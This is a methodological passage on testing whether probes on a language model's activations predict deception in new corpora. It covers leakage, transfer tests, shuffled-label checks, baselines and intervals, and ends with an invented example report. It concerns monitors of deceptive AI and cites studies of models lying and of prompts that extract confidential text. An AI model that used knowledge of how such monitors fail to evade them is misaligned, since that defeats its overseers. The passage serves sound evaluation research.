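If the AUROC within contexts holds up but accuracy and the Brier score get worse, the probe still ranks items properly, but the scale of its scores has shifted and it needs a new threshold or a new constant. Choosing either requires labels from the new corpus. *Latent Undertow* (2026) keeps thresholds fixed across held-out datasets because tuning them on each dataset would test the probe together with a local calibrator.

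The team should also fit a probe on the second corpus and test it on their original one. In the simple model of shared templates and labels, the expected overlap is the same in both directions, but a corpus with strong cues of its own makes a worse fitting set. For example, if the squared length of the corpus-specific part is 4 in one corpus and 0.25 in the other, with the remaining numbers as before, the AUROC is 0.53 when the probe is fitted on the corpus with the larger value and 0.59 when it is fitted on the other. The transferred probe should be fitted on the same number of contexts as the leave-one-context-out probe. In a corpus of ten contexts, that number is nine, and the team should average the results over different choices of the nine.

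The team can move contexts from the second corpus into the fitting set one at a time and score the probe on the remaining ones. The table gives the AUROC the simple model predicts with its original numbers.

| Contexts from the second corpus | Added to the team's ten | Replacing some of the team's ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

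Replacing contexts keeps the size of the fitting set constant, so the rise can't come from having more data. But replacement doesn't show whether the new contexts helped through their cues, their labelling rule or their variety. Contexts from a third corpus provide a control. In the model, adding nine contexts from the third corpus to the team's ten raises the AUROC on the second corpus only to 0.58, while adding nine from the second corpus raises it to 0.72. If both kinds helped equally in practice, the original fitting set was probably too small or too uniform.

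| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Good inside both corpora, poor transfer both ways | Separate cues or labelling rules; relabelling tells which |
| Transfer poor in one direction only | The fitting corpus in that direction is too narrow or has strong cues of its own |
| Poor transfer and a poor score inside the second corpus | Hard items, noisy labels or uninformative features |
| AUROC holds, accuracy or Brier score worsens | Shifted score scale |
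| Contexts from any other corpus help | Fitting set too small or too uniform |
| Only contexts from the second corpus help | Its own cues or labelling rule |
| Good everywhere | A general predictor, or corpora with a common source |

### Building the disjoint test

Before collecting data, the team fixes its claim by writing down the target model, the behaviour, the kind of contexts the claim covers, the score, and the result that would count as success. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* warns that a validation study has little value unless it represents the setting where people will use the predictor.

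The team building a disjoint test lists who or what wrote each context, which templates and older datasets it came from, and who labelled it. Missing a link between contexts can change the conclusion. In *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, the more elaborate method showed a significant gain of 0.96 points on one random seed. An audit then found that two families of datasets shared real footage. With the families regrouped, the gain on the same seed was 0.70 points, which was not significant.

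Building a disjoint test includes removing near-duplicates. Korkmaz's bioLeak, a package for the statistics language R, lists pairs of items that have nearly identical features but lie on opposite sides of a split. In the cancer data, it listed 21,435 such pairs even when whole studies were held out. Korkmaz argues that these pairs did not inflate the results of the careful analysis, because samples from one study always stay together. But pairs on opposite sides of that split must come from different studies, so the argument doesn't cover them. The count also depends on the similarity threshold, and many of the pairs may be similar tumours rather than copies, so a person needs to check a sample of them. Any copies can be removed from the fitting corpus, which leaves the evaluation corpus intact.

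Comparing the text of training and test scenarios can miss that one is a translation of the other. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out one type of scenario at a time and runs its Chinese and English versions separately, so that a probe never trains on a translation of a test scenario.

When complete separation isn't possible, or the team wants to know which shared part matters, it can hold out one part at a time. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies prompts designed to extract confidential text from a model, does this with two tests. One uses new confidential text with familiar attack templates, and the other uses familiar text with new templates. A third, stricter test uses new text and new templates.

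Both corpora need the same definition of the behaviour, and people should check a sample of labels from each. The labels should depend on the behaviour, not on how the text looks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five public sets of labels that say which of two answers is better. Predictors that used only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would give about 50%. In one set, the makers tried to prevent a preference for long answers by ensuring that the preferred answer was never the longer one, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs. A team that removes one cue should therefore check whether it has created the opposite one.

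For a disjoint test, every choice should be made on the fitting corpus, including the layer, features, penalty, scaling, threshold and sign. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains its probes on short factual statements and evaluates them on ten separate deception datasets, but it uses 50 labelled samples from each of three of those datasets to pick its best all-round probe. The probe's results on those three are therefore somewhat less independent than its results on the other seven.

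The team freezes the predictor by saving its weights, scaling statistics, threshold, prompt format and code, ideally with a public timestamp. It also freezes the baselines.

Setting a **minimum number of positives** in advance makes it harder for a team to find a reason to drop whichever contexts went badly. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 positives in an external test, and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* bases the number on the precision the researchers need. Even if all items are independent, it takes about 185 positives and 185 negatives for an AUROC of 0.56 to be two standard deviations above chance. Within a single context, an AUROC from 25 positives and 75 negatives has a standard deviation of 0.07.

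Requiring a minimum number of examples narrows the claim a test can support. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes probes trained on instructed lies and scores them, without refitting, on three other kinds of lie. Two of those test sets had been built without one model, Gemma, because it told fewer than 100 lies. The results therefore don't show how the probes perform on a model that rarely lies in those settings, so a report should list what the minimum excluded.

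A probe should be scored on its evaluation corpus only once. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, built this rule into software. Users can run intermediate evaluations as often as they like, but the software blocks a second final assessment on the same held-out data. The block lasts only one session, so it prevents accidental repeats more than deliberate ones. If the team improves the probe after seeing the result, the new probe needs another evaluation corpus.

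### Nested tuning

If the team tunes the probe and also wants a leave-one-context-out score, it has to choose the settings in an inner loop over the nine scenarios left in each round. Each round can end with different settings, and usually will when the data are pure noise. In one of Korkmaz's examples with no real signal, three rounds ended with penalties of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003. For the final predictor, bioLeak takes the median of each numerical setting and the most frequent value of each other setting.

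With several fitting corpora, the inner loop can leave out a whole corpus at a time, which favours settings that work across corpora. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *WILDS* found that choosing models on data from new sources worked at least as well as choosing them on data from familiar sources. It cites an earlier study of other image benchmarks that found the opposite, and suggests that the study may have had too few sources and too much variation between them.

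### Shuffled labels

The faster version of the shuffle test keeps the forecasts and shuffles only the labels used for scoring. In Korkmaz's simulations of cross-validation on data with no signal, it gave a false alarm in 7.8% of runs instead of the intended 5%, and in 10.5% with 100 features. Refitting the predictor after each shuffle should bring the rate down to 5%, but the simulations did not include this because it would have taken over 100 hours.

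For leave-one-context-out, the team should rerun the whole analysis after each shuffle, including the choice of layer and features. If the within-context scores after shuffling average above 0.5, some step is using held-out labels. No shuffle test can reveal a shared template, because shuffling also breaks the link between template and label. A significant result doesn't show whether the analysis leaks. In Korkmaz's simulations with a real signal, the low-compute test was significant in 84% of runs that had no leak.

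For a frozen probe on a separate corpus, shuffling the evaluation labels within contexts, without refitting the probe, is enough to rule out chance, because those labels played no part in fitting. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels from the fitting corpus is a stricter test of whether a probe fitted on the real labels does better than a random direction. If the activations in the simple model vary along 100 dimensions, the AUROCs of random probes on a new corpus have a standard deviation of about 0.04, however many items the corpus contains. About one in twenty would fall outside the range from 0.42 to 0.58. An AUROC of 0.56 could therefore be significantly above 0.5 but no better than those of many random probes.

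### Baselines

The simplest baseline always forecasts the base rate of the fitting data. Its AUROC within contexts is 0.5. If the base rate is $b_E$ in the fitting corpus and $b_D$ in the evaluation corpus, its Brier score is

$$b_D(1-b_D) + (b_E - b_D)^2$$

With $b_E$ at 0.40 and $b_D$ at 0.20, this gives a score of 0.20. Forecasting the evaluation corpus's own rate would give 0.16, but nobody knows that rate before labelling the corpus, so a fair comparison uses the baseline score of 0.20. In leave-one-context-out, the baseline rate has to be recomputed for every round, just as the predictor is refitted.

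To measure how much the probe's activations add, the team fits a baseline that uses only surface features, such as length, punctuation and common words, on the same contexts as the probe. A baseline that needs no fitting, such as a language model's rating of each prompt, shows whether the new corpus is harder.

### Intervals over contexts and corpora

A confidence interval should reflect what would vary if someone repeated the study on the cases the claim covers. If the claim covers new scenarios, the team resamples scenarios. It draws ten scenarios with replacement from the original ten, averages their AUROCs, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. With only ten scenarios, this interval is nearly a fifth too narrow, so the standard t-distribution formula is safer. Resampling the 1,000 items instead would give an interval of about ±0.03 around an AUROC of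 0.78, half as wide as the interval over scenarios in the earlier example.

Repeating cross-validation on the same data doesn't show how much a result would change with new data. Korkmaz's package compares a careful and a careless analysis over 20 repeats, using the same folds for both. On the cancer data, the gap between them is 0.18, with an interval of 0.172 to 0.186. That interval shows only how stable the gap is across different splits of the same 14 studies, and a new set of studies could give a very different gap.

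Claims about how well a predictor works on new corpora need a confidence interval calculated across corpora. In *Latent Undertow*, accuracy varied across 29 held-out datasets with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 across five ordinary folds. With only two corpora, the interval is too wide to be useful. If their AUROCs are 0.56 and 0.61, for example, the interval is ±0.32 around the average, so the team should report both AUROCs instead.

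### An example of a complete report

The figures in this table are invented. The team claims its probe can rank prompts by how likely the target model is to deceive, before the model answers and even in scenarios written by other teams. The team fitted and tuned the probe on corpus A, froze it, and scored it once on corpus B and once on corpus C. It had decided beforehand to drop any context with fewer than 25 deceptive items.

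| | A, leaving out one context | B, frozen probe | C, frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts scored (dropped) | 10 (0) | 10 (2) | 14 (1) |
| Deceptive / honest items | 400 / 600 | 310 / 690 | 420 / 980 |
| AUROC within contexts | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 95% interval over contexts | 0.72–0.84 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Middle 95% after refitting on shuffled labels | 0.42–0.58 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.42–0.58 |
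| AUROC of surface features | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| AUROC of an unfitted language model's rating | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of a new probe, leaving out one context of this corpus | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Brier score, probe / base rate from A | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.22 |

The probe works on the team's own scenarios, though surface features do nearly as well there. On corpus B, it does no better than many probes fitted on shuffled labels. On corpus C, it has some skill, but its probabilities are worse than a constant forecast. Harder items don't explain the drop, because new probes fitted inside B and C do well and the language model's rating scores about the same on all three corpora. Until the team relabels B and C under its own rule, it can't tell whether the probe does worse because the cues it relied on are missing or because the labels were assigned differently. The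 team can recommend the probe for scenarios from its own templates, but the language model's rating, which needs no fitting, is the better choice for other teams' scenarios.
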